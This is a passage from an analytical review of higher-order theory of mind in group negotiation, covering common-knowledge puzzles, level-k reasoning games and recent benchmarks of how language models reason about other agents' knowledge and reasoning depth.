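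Evidence from people in a three-player game also points to diminishing returns. In *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, Ficici and Pfeffer (2008) had people play a version of Colored Trails in which the two bidders could not see each other's chips, then built models to predict the bidders' offers. The simplest model ignored the other players' reasoning. In a better one, the bidder considered how the responder would react, and in more elaborate ones, the bidder also considered what the rival might offer.

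Ficici and Pfeffer concluded that people reason about the other players, including what chips a rival might be holding. More sophisticated models predicted people's offers better, but the improvements got smaller as the models needed more computation. When they used the models to build computer players, copying human behaviour worked better than calculating the best reply to it. Building a negotiating agent around a precise prediction of its rivals is therefore risky, because a slightly wrong prediction can make the "best" reply a poor one.

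### Whether second order is enough

A developer could reasonably conclude that second-order theory of mind is enough. It captures most of the gain in the simulations, and deeper reasoning risks overestimating simple rivals. Even with learning, which reduces that risk, third-order reasoning added little. If real negotiations are similar, a model that passes a sound second-order test has the theory of mind it needs, and failing a third-order test is little cause for concern.

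The main weakness of this conclusion is that the three-player game leaves out much of what could make deeper reasoning useful. De Weerd and colleagues themselves expect that higher orders may help more when players can't see each other's goals and chips, because a bidder would then have to consider what each offer reveals and what a rival might be trying to hide. They also note that the game has only one round of offers. With several rounds, Ana could use an early offer to influence what Ben expects her to do later.

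Cho's passivity may be the most serious limitation. Cho never considers what the bidders believe, so a bidder has no reason to think about Cho's beliefs about anyone else. Only Ana and Ben model each other's beliefs. A responder who knew that Ana feared being outbid could hint at a better offer from Ben, and Ana would then have to judge what Cho thinks she believes about Ben. De Weerd and colleagues say that letting the responder make offers would give both sides more reason to consider each other's beliefs.

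The game also ends in a deal between two of the players, so it can't produce a case like the warehouse agreement, where all three must sign and Cho's vote depends on what Cho thinks Ben expects. None of these simulations had more than three players. They are good evidence about competing for a customer, but much weaker evidence about reaching an agreement that everyone has to accept.

The first premise therefore holds only in a limited form. In groups, third-order beliefs can decide what someone does, particularly when people have secrets or their commitments depend on each other. But the simulations give little reason to think a negotiator needs such beliefs for ordinary bidding, where most of the benefit comes from knowing what the other side wants and what a rival is likely to offer.

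## Common knowledge and agreement in groups

When commitments depend on each other, chains of beliefs about other people's beliefs can become very long. In the warehouse deal, Cho would sign only if Cho thought Ben expected Cho to, and the chain could continue from there. Game theorists have found agreements for which no finite number of layers of belief is enough. Groups still reach such agreements every day, because a meeting or a signed document can make every layer true at once.

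### Mutual and common knowledge

A fact is first-order mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. It is second-order mutual knowledge if everyone knows that everyone knows it. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define all the orders by repeating this step. If E¹p means that everyone in the group knows p, then

Eᵏ⁺¹p = everyone in the group knows Eᵏp

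and p is common knowledge if Eᵏp holds for every k. Beliefs can be false, but only true things count as knowledge.

Third-order mutual knowledge among three people requires all twelve third-order chains and all the shorter ones to hold, so it fails if any chain fails.

### Three muddy children

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho are children with mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other two foreheads but not their own, and nobody mentions the mud. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. He then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that they are muddy, and they answer at the same time. The children are truthful and reason perfectly, and they all know this about each other. All three say no the first two times and yes the third time.

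Before the father spoke, each child already knew that someone was muddy, because each could see two muddy foreheads. Each also knew that the others knew. Ana, for example, could see that Ben could see Cho's muddy forehead. But Ana did not know that Ben knew that Cho knew, which is third-order knowledge. As far as she could tell, she might be clean. If she were, Ben would see mud only on Cho and might think he was clean too, and in that case Cho would see no mud.

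| Point of view | Who might be the only muddy ones |
|---|---|
| Reality | Ana, Ben and Cho |
| What Ana thinks possible | Ben and Cho |
| What Ana thinks Ben might think possible | Cho |
| What Ana thinks Ben might think Cho might think possible | nobody |

Before the announcement, Ana therefore doesn't know that Ben knows that Cho knows there is any mud. The announcement rules out the last row, and each round of answers rules out another. If only Cho were muddy, Cho would see two clean foreheads and say yes the first time. If only Ben and Cho were muddy, they would realize it after the first round and say yes the second time. When Ben and Cho say no a second time, Ana knows that she is muddy. Ben and Cho reason the same way about themselves.

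Halpern and Moses prove that without the announcement, the children would go on saying no forever. It would not have helped if the father had told each child secretly, because each child also had to know that the others had heard the news.

The father's announcement creates common knowledge, but *Common knowledge revisited* points out that the children need only mutual knowledge of an order equal to the number of muddy children. With three muddy children, the puzzle is therefore a clear case in which third-order knowledge changes what people do. It is weaker evidence of how often negotiators need such knowledge, because negotiators, unlike the children in the puzzle, can usually ask each other questions.

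### The electronic mail game

Some problems require common knowledge. In a puzzle that computer scientists have discussed since the 1970s, two generals win if they attack together, but either loses if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger who might not get through, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

No number of confirmations is enough for the two generals to coordinate an attack. Suppose some number were enough, and take the smallest such number. The general who sent the last message would have to attack without knowing whether it had arrived, so the other general would have to attack even if it hadn't. The last message would therefore be unnecessary and a smaller number would be enough, which is a contradiction.

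Unlike the generals, few negotiators insist on certainty. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) showed that coordination can also fail when people accept some risk and act on what they expect to gain.

In a simplified version, Ana and Ben can each invest in a warehouse that is worth having only if demand is high. There is a 49% chance of high demand, the figure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, and only Ana finds out whether demand is high. If it is and both invest, each gains 2. Anyone who invests alone, or when demand is low, loses 4, and anyone who doesn't invest gets 0.

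If demand is high, Ana's computer emails Ben's, which sends a confirmation. Her computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each person sees only how many messages their own computer has sent. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. If demand is low, Ana doesn't invest.
2. If Ben has heard nothing, there is a 99% chance that demand is low, so he doesn't invest.
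3. If Ana's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation, either her message or Ben's confirmation got lost. It is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, that her message did, because his confirmation could get lost only if hers had arrived. Ben won't invest if he has heard nothing. The chance that he invests is therefore below half, and Ana needs it to be above two-thirds for investing to pay. She doesn't invest.
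4. If Ben's computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, he makes the same calculation about Ana and doesn't invest either.

The same reasoning applies to any number of messages. When demand is high, the computers send 100 messages on average before one gets lost, yet Ana and Ben never invest. If high demand were common knowledge, they could both invest and gain 2 each.

### A deal that needs three signatures

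Now suppose that Ana, Ben and Cho must each pay for a share of the warehouse by Friday, and that each will sign only if they are sure the other two will. Ana emails the others to say she is ready, and both reply only to her to confirm. She now knows that everyone knows she is ready, but Ben has not heard from Cho. So Ana emails them both again to say that both have confirmed.

Once that email arrives, everyone knows that everyone knows. But Ben can't tell whether Cho received it. Without it, Cho wouldn't know that Ben had confirmed and so wouldn't sign. Ben therefore won't sign either. Another round of emails would add a layer of knowledge, but whoever sent the last email still couldn't tell whether it had arrived.

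Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, found that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when more than two players meet publicly but never all together, so meetings in pairs may not solve the problem. According to De Jaegher and Rosenkranz (2009), in *Three is a crowd*, standard ways of ruling out inefficient outcomes predict that two players will communicate efficiently, but larger groups need formal rules about who talks to whom and when. Larger groups aren't bound to fail, since De Jaegher (2015), in *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multi-Player Electronic Mail Game*, found that they may settle on an arrangement in which they require only a few of the available confirmations.

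The deal fails because of several assumptions, and most real negotiations break at least one. The easiest to remove is the assumption that each party commits separately. If the contract binds nobody until all three have signed, Ben risks little by signing first and doesn't need to know what Cho thinks he will do.

The size of the loss matters too, unless the parties insist on certainty. If investing alone cost Ana 1 instead of 4, she would need only a one-in-three chance that Ben would invest. A single unconfirmed email could then be enough, if Ben would invest on receiving it.

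The argument also assumes that everyone reasons perfectly and that this is common knowledge. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, rejects this assumption because models that use it predict that people won't coordinate even when coordinating would be rational. If Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that Ben will simply invest after two confirmations, she should invest as well. I think this is the argument's least plausible assumption about people, and it is no more plausible for language models, whose reasoning is often unreliable.

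### How people manage without the chain

People seldom reason this far. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, tested this in three experiments with 802 people, who played in pairs. In the game, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. They want to meet in the canteen, but only if both arrive before 9:00. Otherwise both should go to their offices. If they go to different places, both receive a heavy penalty.

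Going to the canteen is never completely safe. Someone who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague who arrives at 9:00 and has to go to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:40 may have a colleague who arrives at 8:50 and has that same worry, and so on back to 8:10. If both players always went to the office, each could keep $9.80 of a $10 bonus, but the 680 players recruited online kept $2.36 on average.

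About 90% of players went to the canteen when they arrived at 8:40, and about half did at 8:50. Fewer than 4% said afterwards that no time was safe. When asked about arriving at 8:10, 89% said it was common knowledge that both colleagues had arrived before 9:00. But a player who arrives at 8:10 can be sure only of fourth-order mutual knowledge. That figure may overstate the confusion, since in everyday English "common knowledge" means something widely known.

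Treating a few layers of "I know that you know" as common knowledge often worked well. When both players arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 80% of the time. But almost half of the pairs with a player who arrived at 8:50 ended up in different places. The shortcut is therefore riskiest when one party is close to backing out.

Bolander and colleagues did not let the players talk, but negotiators can usually create common knowledge instead of reasoning towards it. The philosopher David Lewis explained how in 1969. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho sit around a table and read the final terms aloud. The reading gives each of them reason to believe three things: that the reading is taking place, that the others have reason to believe this too, and that these are the terms. Every further layer follows from these three, so nobody has to work through the layers one by one.

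Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall described two ways a group can get common knowledge, as Halpern and Moses explain. One is to be present together when something happens, as the children were when their father spoke. The other is to belong to the same community, such as licensed drivers, who all know what a red light means. Halpern and Moses also give the example of a handshake that seals an agreement. A contract that all the parties sign can have the same effect, as long as they have read it and can see that the others have signed the same text.

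One objection is that no meeting is perfectly public. Somebody on a video call may lose the sound for a moment, and Ana may wonder whether Ben noticed. Halpern and Moses prove that practical computer networks cannot achieve common knowledge in the strict sense. They answer that a group can still safely act as if it had common knowledge, provided that nothing its members later encounter will contradict the assumption. That is good enough for most contracts.

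### Apperly's reply to Dunbar

If people can rely on public events, long belief chains may explain little of their social skill. In the commentary *What makes social abilities sophisticated?*, Apperly (2025) argues that recursive reasoning about minds is not the source of this sophistication in humans. Apperly is responding to Robin Dunbar, one of the researchers behind MoToMQA, who attributes human social sophistication partly to an ability to follow more and more layers of mental states. Apperly considers the evidence for that explanation weak. Apperly also worked on the experiments by Wilson and colleagues, in which people did badly on stories that required them to follow most of a long chain.

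This supports the view that a negotiator can be skilled without reasoning at high orders, but it does not show what the skill consists of. Apperly sees this as a gap in the whole field's understanding, not just in Dunbar's account. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill add in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (2026) that researchers have concentrated on whether people have the necessary concepts and neglected how well they use them. The same criticism applies to many tests of language models. We can infer only a limited amount about models from Apperly's argument, however, because people may have other social skills that models lack.

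### Familiar puzzles with the details changed

Models have probably seen the muddy children puzzle many times in training, so they may solve it by recognising it. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, March 2026) tested eight models on progressively less familiar versions. The model plays one of ten characters. It is told what that character can see, what was announced and how everyone has answered so far, and must say whether the character has the hidden property by answering yes, no or "I don't know".

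The researchers first used 1,320 ordinary muddy children puzzles. They then replaced the children with gymnasts who might have qualified for an Olympic final, sometimes giving a famous gymnast's name to someone who hadn't qualified. The last version had 374 puzzles in which each gymnast knew the results of only some of the others. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. The last column is based on a sample of 100 pieces of written reasoning per version.

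| Version | Correct answers | Reasoning that relied on a known puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Muddy children | 97.6% | 62% |
| Gymnasts | 96.7% | 54% |
| Gymnasts with partial views | 66.8% | 15% |

Changing who could see what affected the models' performance far more than changing the story, which had little effect. Gabay and colleagues conclude that models do well by matching a new puzzle to a familiar one, and struggle when they have to reason about knowledge from scratch.

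The last version also requires a harder calculation. When everyone can see everyone else, a short formula gives the round in which somebody first knows the answer, but no such formula exists for partial views. If the announcement is that at most two of the ten gymnasts qualified, the solver has to check 56 possible combinations against what each gymnast could see, and repeat the check after every round. The fall in accuracy could come from the length of the calculation as well as the unfamiliar pattern. The researchers did not test people for comparison.

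In another version of the study, the researchers asked for an answer only in the round when a character could first work it out, so "I don't know" was always wrong. They scored the models from 0 to 1 by averaging performance on the yes and no cases, so random guessing between yes and no would score about 0.5. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a large Qwen model scored at least 0.99 when everyone could see everyone else, but between 0.34 and 0.61 with partial views.

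Claude Opus 4.6 got only 46% right even on the ordinary puzzle, so the researchers left it out of the main analysis. As in the Hi-ToM experiment, they asked for the answer before the explanation, which may be why the score was low.

The version with partial views most resembles a negotiation with private conversations, where an agent has to work out what others concluded from information that only some of them had. These results are a reason to doubt that solving the textbook puzzle shows a model can do this, although all the models tested are now old.

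### Choosing the same word

A second study, *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026), tested whether models can act on the difference between what they know and what both sides know. Two copies of a model each chose one of four words without communicating, and they won only if they chose the same word. The aim was to find a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on separately because it stands out to all of them.

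In one example, one copy plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other. Both players also learn from the instructions who knows what.

| Who knows the other player's job | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | stitches | The word fits both jobs |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon's job is the only one both know |
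| Neither | bicycle | Neither can expect the other to think of their own job |

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten such pairs of jobs, with three states of knowledge and three prompts, for a total of 1,260 games. One prompt asked only for a word, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third told the model to think about what the other player knew.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time, whether both players knew each other's jobs or only one did. Most of the other models failed in more than half of the games even when both knew. When only one player knew, their success rates were around 20% to 30%. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time, so these models still did better than chance.

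The models did worst when neither player knew the other's job. Even with the prompt about the other player's knowledge, most succeeded only 10% to 30% of the time, and with the other prompts they almost always failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without that prompt. When the models failed, they usually chose the word for their own job, as if the other player could know it. An agent that made this mistake in a negotiation might predict Cho's vote using a private promise from Ben that Cho has never heard of.

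There are reasons for some caution about the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other models. Gemini also wrote the scenarios and judged the written reasoning, so its own associations may have shaped the expected answers. It was the only leading model in the study, and most of the others were small. Each combination of model, prompt and state of knowledge had ten games, so one game changes a score by ten percentage points. Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested people, who might not all see "bicycle" as the obvious choice either.

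### One public channel or several private ones

These results give developers a practical reason to care about where an agent's messages go. *DICE* (2026), a method for coordinating language-model agents, treats the shared transcript as common knowledge and each agent's own notes and documents as private. This assumption is more reasonable for software agents than for people, because a program can give every agent the same text. But each agent also has to know that the others received it, and the assumption fails if an agent loses track of an early message.

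*CalBench* (2026), a test in which agents schedule meetings, uses three arrangements that a negotiation could also use: private messages, a group chat for the people in a meeting, and a group chat for everyone. In a chat that includes all the parties, an agent can keep one record of what everyone has heard. If Ana, Ben and Cho also talk in pairs, the agent needs to track three more conversations and remember which facts it learned privately.

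Private channels are still useful. Ana may want to tell Ben her reservation value without telling Cho, or to test an idea before anyone has to reject it in public. Bolander and colleagues note that people in negotiations are good at using higher-order reasoning to stop something from becoming common knowledge, or to form alliances based on what only some of them know. An agent that cannot follow these tactics may be at a disadvantage even if it keeps a careful public record.

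Private messages, though, can be surprisingly ineffective at winning a group's agreement. *Going Public* (2026) studies someone who runs a test and sends messages to a group before it makes a collective decision. Using the same test, this person can reach any equilibrium outcome with public messages that they can reach with private ones. When the messages are private, each member votes the same way whichever message arrives, so telling people different things doesn't help. A public message may be more credible. The theorem covers one sender and a vote, not several parties who trade offers, but it suggests that a mediator gains little by telling each side privately that the others have agreed.

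A sensible arrangement lets agents explore offers privately but has them close the deal in a channel everyone can see, with one text that takes effect only when all parties have signed. This removes most of the need for long chains of beliefs about beliefs when they agree. It does not help an agent work out what Ben and Cho promised each other beforehand, or whether Ben intends to keep his word.

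## Reasoning depth and the need to match a partner's

A belief question fixes how many layers to work through, but a negotiator choosing a move has to decide that for herself. Ana can stop at what Ben will offer, go on to what Ben expects her to offer, or go further still. Reasoning depth is the number of these rounds of "I expect you to expect" that a player works through before choosing. Ana could answer every nested belief question correctly and still stop after one round, because it doesn't occur to her to continue or because she doubts that Ben does. Another player could make a clever-looking move out of habit and still fail the questions.

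Children's results suggest that a child can pass a belief test without being able to apply the same reasoning in a game. Most children can pass the ice-cream van test by the age of nine. But Grueneisen (2015) describes a competitive computer game in which nine- and ten-year-olds reliably allowed for an opponent's next move, but not for the opponent's prediction of their own. *Children's strategy use when playing strategic games* (2014) cites *Children's Application of Theory of Mind in Reasoning and Language* (Flobbe, Verbrugge and colleagues, 2008) as a sign that performance in such games is not clearly related to performance on belief tests at that age. Games also require planning, so a child may lose for reasons unrelated to theory of mind.

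### Guessing two thirds of the average

Economists describe reasoning depth with level-k models. A level-zero player doesn't think about the other players. A level-one player assumes everyone else is at level zero and chooses the best reply, a level-two player assumes everyone else is at level one, and so on.

The usual illustration is a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-zero players pick at random, so they average 50. A level-one player therefore picks two thirds of 50, which is 33.3, and a level-two player picks two thirds of that. In a large group, the level-k guess is

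sₖ = 50 × (2/3)ᵏ

If everyone reasoned without limit, and expected the others to, they would all pick zero.

*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) assumes that each player expects a mix of all the lower levels, in their true proportions. This is more plausible than assuming that everybody else is exactly one level down. The mix follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average number of reasoning steps. If that average is 1.5, there are three level-one players for every two at level zero. A level-two player then expects an average guess of 40 and picks two-thirds of that, 26.7.

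| Level | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 22.5 |

*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) combines the two models in one formula, with level-k as the extreme case in which a player gives weight only to the level just below their own.

In the second model, additional steps of reasoning soon stop changing a player's guess, because very few people are at the higher levels. Camerer and colleagues found a median of 1.61 steps across 24 sets of results from this game, and values between one and two fitted nearly 100 games of various kinds. They suggest 1.5 as a general estimate. If that holds in negotiation, a negotiator facing people will rarely need more than two or three steps, which counts against the premise that groups require higher orders of theory of mind.

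People can reason further than 1.5 steps. When the same group plays repeatedly, the average guess moves towards zero. A player may also stop at a low level because they expect the others to reason little. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played in groups of three. They picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, mainly because more of them chose zero against the models. The students overestimated the models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which had both picked 50.

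### When deeper reasoning does worse

The best reply to a level-one player is a level-two move. Suppose nine people all guess 33.3. A tenth person would win by guessing 22.2 but lose to the other nine by guessing 6.6, the level-five number.

*General Social Agents* (2025) describes a game by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein that shows more clearly how overestimating a partner's reasoning depth can lower a player's earnings. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. Anyone who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other player gets 20 more. A level-zero player, who doesn't consider the other player at all, asks for 20, and each higher level asks for one shekel less. Against a level-one player, a level-two player collects 38 shekels, but a level-five player collects only 15, five fewer than a level-zero player would. Bidders in Colored Trails also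 did worse when they overestimated a simple rival.

In the two-thirds game with only two players, the lower number is always closer to two thirds of the average, so a player who guesses zero can't lose, whatever the other player believes. With three players, a good guess depends on what the others will do, so in this game adding a third player creates a need for theory of mind.

### Pairing agents of different orders

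Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested what happens when two cooperating agents reason to different depths. They built ToM-0, ToM-1 and ToM-2 agents from Llama 3.3 70B. As in Colored Trails, agents above ToM-0 assume that the other player reasons one order lower than they do. But here they choose a move that fits the move they predict, instead of trying to beat it.

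Each prediction is a separate step in the agent's program, which is safer than telling a model how deeply to think. Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (*Belief Without Behavior*, 2026) gave such instructions to small models that process images and text, and saw no reliable change in the models' behavior.

The agents in Mu and colleagues' study could not talk to each other. In the simplest task, they each chose A or B 15 times and earned five points whenever their choices differed. They started from a round in which their choices had matched, and remembered either the partner's last choice or a running total. In two grid games, each agent had to reach its own square without blocking the other. In the last task, a version of the video game Overcooked, the agents shared a kitchen and had to make and deliver onion soup. The researchers ran each pairing 30 times and counted a failed run as taking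 the maximum number of moves, which was 30 in the grid games and 100 in the kitchen.

| Task | Orders one apart | All other pairings |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, last choice remembered (points out of 75) | 75 | 0 |
| A or B, totals remembered (points out of 75) | 75 | 0–22 |
| First grid game (moves) | 5.9–6.1 | 23.4–30 |
| Second grid game (moves) | 7.1–8.1 | 29.9–30 |
| Overcooked (moves) | 43.8–51.0 | 83.5–100 |

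Agents work well together when their theory-of-mind (ToM) orders differ by one, and badly when their orders are equal. Suppose two agents must choose different actions, and both chose A last time. A ToM-0 agent switches to B. A ToM-1 agent expects that switch and stays with A, so the pair succeeds. But two ToM-1 agents each expect the other to switch, so both keep choosing A.

The A-or-B scores are weaker evidence for the one-apart rule than they appear. A ToM-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches, as a ToM-0 agent does. By the same logic, a ToM-3 agent would stay, and would coordinate perfectly with a ToM-0 partner three orders below it. Coordination in this task depends on one order being odd and the other even. Mu and colleagues tested agents only up to second order, so their pairings can't distinguish this explanation from the one-apart rule.

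The rule also weakened when Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the model's choices more random. When agents remembered only the last choice, pairs of ToM-0 and ToM-2 agents scored 64 to 66 points, while pairs of ToM-1 and ToM-2 agents, which should have matched, scored 47 to 61. Mu and colleagues conclude that matching matters most when few moves will work and the agents choose reliably. They changed both conditions at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

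### An agent that estimates its partner's order

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that works out its partner's order during play:

1. Three simulated partners, one at each order from zero to two, predict the real partner's next move.
2. The agent selects one of these predictions, favouring the simulated partners that have made fewer mistakes.
3. It chooses the move that fits the prediction.
4. It sees what the partner really did and updates the record of mistakes.

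The study tested two ways of selecting a prediction. Follow-the-Leader always uses the prediction of the simulated partner with the fewest mistakes. Hedge picks a simulated partner at random, favoring the more accurate ones. Under Hedge, if only one of the three is wrong in the first round, its chance of being picked falls from 33% to about 16%.

With partners of fixed order, both versions did almost as well as a correctly matched agent. Follow-the-Leader scored 75 points in the A-or-B task with ToM-0 and ToM-2 partners and 70 with ToM-1 partners, a loss of one round. In Overcooked, the two versions took 44 to 58 moves.

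Two Follow-the-Leader agents playing each other scored zero in the A-or-B task because each kept adjusting to a partner that was making the same adjustment. Two Hedge agents scored 64 to 68 because chance soon led them to make different choices. Agents using a much simpler method, flipping a coin until their choices differed and then keeping those choices, would lose one round on average and score about 70.

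The adaptive agent also had only a small advantage over a good conventional agent. In Overcooked games with a wider pool of partners, including a planning program, the adaptive agent averaged 48 or 49 moves, depending on the version, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning averaged 49.

The study is good evidence that extra reasoning depth can hurt, but it doesn't test the conflicting interests found in negotiation. The same outcome is always best for both agents, so neither has a reason to hide how it reasons. The agents also can't tell each other their choices ("I'll take A"), which would be the obvious way to coordinate.

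### How deeply current models reason

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models to play the two-thirds game. Among the 21 that distinguished between types of opponent, the median guess was 20 against people and 0 against other AI models. Kim interprets the difference as self-awareness, but a belief that AI models are more logical than people would explain most of it. The result shows at least that a model's reasoning depth can change with the label given to its opponent.

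If people averaged 30, 20 would be an excellent guess, since it is two thirds of 30. The models may have worked this out, or their training data may have included descriptions of the experiments. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites another study in which leading models guessed around 18 while people guessed 37. The target was therefore about 25, and the models' lower guesses overestimated how deeply people would reason.

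Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, looked for games that models could not solve from memory and in which each level of reasoning leads to a different move. Some bargaining games fail the second condition. If a level-zero player claims certain items, the best reply is to claim the rest, and the best reply to that is the original claim, so level two looks the same as level zero.

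They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B in four games, against opponents from level zero to level nine. The models either read a description of the opponent's level or had to infer it from 30 past moves, which included some random variation. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models. Its last column uses the least random opponents.

| Game | Opponent's level described | Level inferred from past moves |
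|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest in every game when it knew the opponent's level, and beyond level four it usually stopped reasoning one step too early. Zhang and Sarkar checked its written reasoning and found that the individual best replies were correct but the chain was too short.

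The very low scores in the Nash demand game are probably weak evidence about theory of mind. Each player demands between 1 and 20 points. If the demands total 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, the player with the lower demand gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing. A simulated level-one opponent demands 19 about 41% of the time and usually a little less the rest of the time. Zhang and Sarkar count 18 as the correct reply because it is the best reply to 19. Against the opponent's full range of demands, though, 18 earns 5.9 points on average and 15 earns 10.5, so a model that replied sensibly to the moves it saw would have been marked wrong.

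Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, found better adaptation in repeated rock-paper-scissors. GPT-5 (August 2025) faced opponents programmed to reason at level zero, one or two. Its moves most often fitted reasoning one level above the opponent's, and it scored higher than people against all three. People and an older DeepSeek model failed to adapt to the level-two opponent. However, people had three seconds per choice, and the analysis of levels left out the 45% of rounds in which no level was clearly the best fit.

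Not all models adapt automatically. Teo's Qwen 2.5 agents, which are older and smaller, kept contributing about the same amount or more over ten rounds of a four-player game in which people gradually gave less.

### Partners of different depths

With several partners, there may be no single reasoning depth to match. Suppose Ana plays the two-thirds game against Ben, who guesses 50, and Cho, who guesses 22.2. One step above Ben is 33.3 and one step above Cho is 14.8, but Ana loses to Cho with either guess. To win, she has to respond to both players' guesses together, for example by guessing 20.

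Ana could match Ben's and Cho's reasoning depths separately if she made each of them a private offer. A proposal to the whole group has to work for both at once, and they may also be reacting to each other. Cho might reason at a different depth about each counterpart, thinking carefully about Ben, a familiar rival, and hardly at all about Ana. Players also have beliefs about the mix of depths in a group. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) points out that a level-three player has to consider how level-two players think the others divide between levels zero and one.

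An adaptive agent could track its prediction mistakes for each partner if it could see their individual moves. If it saw only the group's result, it would have to compare combinations of orders. With three possible orders for each of four partners, there are 81 combinations, and a negotiation may end before the agent has seen enough rounds to choose among them.

The experiments with larger groups do not test how an agent handles partners who reason at different depths. In Zhang and Sarkar's five-player ring, each player's two neighbours are always at the same level. Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation*, had one manager agent predict the actions of four engineer agents. A manager with first-order theory of mind predicted them better than one with second-order in 14 of 20 comparisons. That fits the idea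 that an agent should match the depth of simple partners, but the experiment set the order of theory of mind only for the manager. Shao and colleagues propose letting agents choose partners whose actions they predict well, but negotiators can seldom choose their partners.

*Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) put 50 GPT-5 agents in a game where each decided whether to join a shared project that became more valuable as more agents joined. When the agents had no history to learn from, the number who joined was typically about 7 away from the equilibrium, the number who would join if everyone reasoned perfectly and expected the others to. When the agents' payoffs depended more on each other, the gap doubled to 14. But an agent that correctly expects the others to miss the equilibrium may do better by departing from it too, so this gap doesn't measure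 how well the agents matched one another.

*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a mixed group with a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide troops among battlefields. Each match was still between two players, but each strategy had to do well against a varied field. People's strategies beat those of several popular models. People hardly changed their strategies when the set of opponents changed, so a good general strategy may sometimes work better than careful matching.

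When everyone in a group tries to stay one step ahead, the best depth of reasoning may keep changing. Frey and Goldstone (2013), in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, saw this in groups playing a game similar to rock-paper-scissors that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. Players reasoned about two steps deep, and their choices moved in stable cycles instead of settling. A direct test for language models would put one adaptive agent with two partners whose orders of theory of mind are known and different, and let those partners react to each other as well.

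## Knowing a counterpart's mind and using the knowledge

In the guessing and matching games, every player knew what the others were trying to win. Negotiators usually have to find this out. Suppose Ana is selling a machine to Ben. He tells her that he needs delivery in May, which she could repeat to anyone who asked. He doesn't tell her that a long warranty matters more to him than the price, but she might work it out because he keeps conceding on price but not on the warranty. She can then charge him a lot for the warranty or include it for free.

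To negotiate with Ben, Ana must be able to state what he wants or believes when he has made it plain, infer it when he hasn't, and use it to get a better deal. A model can have one of these abilities without the next, so only some negotiation failures would be related to how deeply beliefs are nested. The failures are easiest to tell apart in two-party talks, because an agent has only one counterpart to follow.

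### Questions about campsite negotiations

An early test of the first ability used CaSiNo, a collection of dialogues in which pairs of people play neighbours at a campsite and divide packages of food, water and firewood. In *NegotiationToM*, Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2024) asked models questions after each round of 395 of these dialogues. One question asks which items a person most and least wants, which is first-order, since a want counts as a layer. Another asks what that person thinks the other one wants, which is second-order. A model gets credit only if it places all three items correctly.

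GPT-4, prompted to think step by step, got 63% of the first-order questions and 58% of the second-order questions right. Three graduate students got 91% of each right. The gap was wider over whole conversations. GPT-4 got every second-order question right in 14% of the conversations, compared with 75% for the students.

The second-order questions add little to the first-order ones, because both people hear every word and the researchers labelled each person's wants by what the conversation had revealed so far. In the example Chan and colleagues print, what each person thinks the other wants therefore always matches what the other wants. In You and colleagues' terms, one event determines both layers. The students' identical scores on the two questions fit this.

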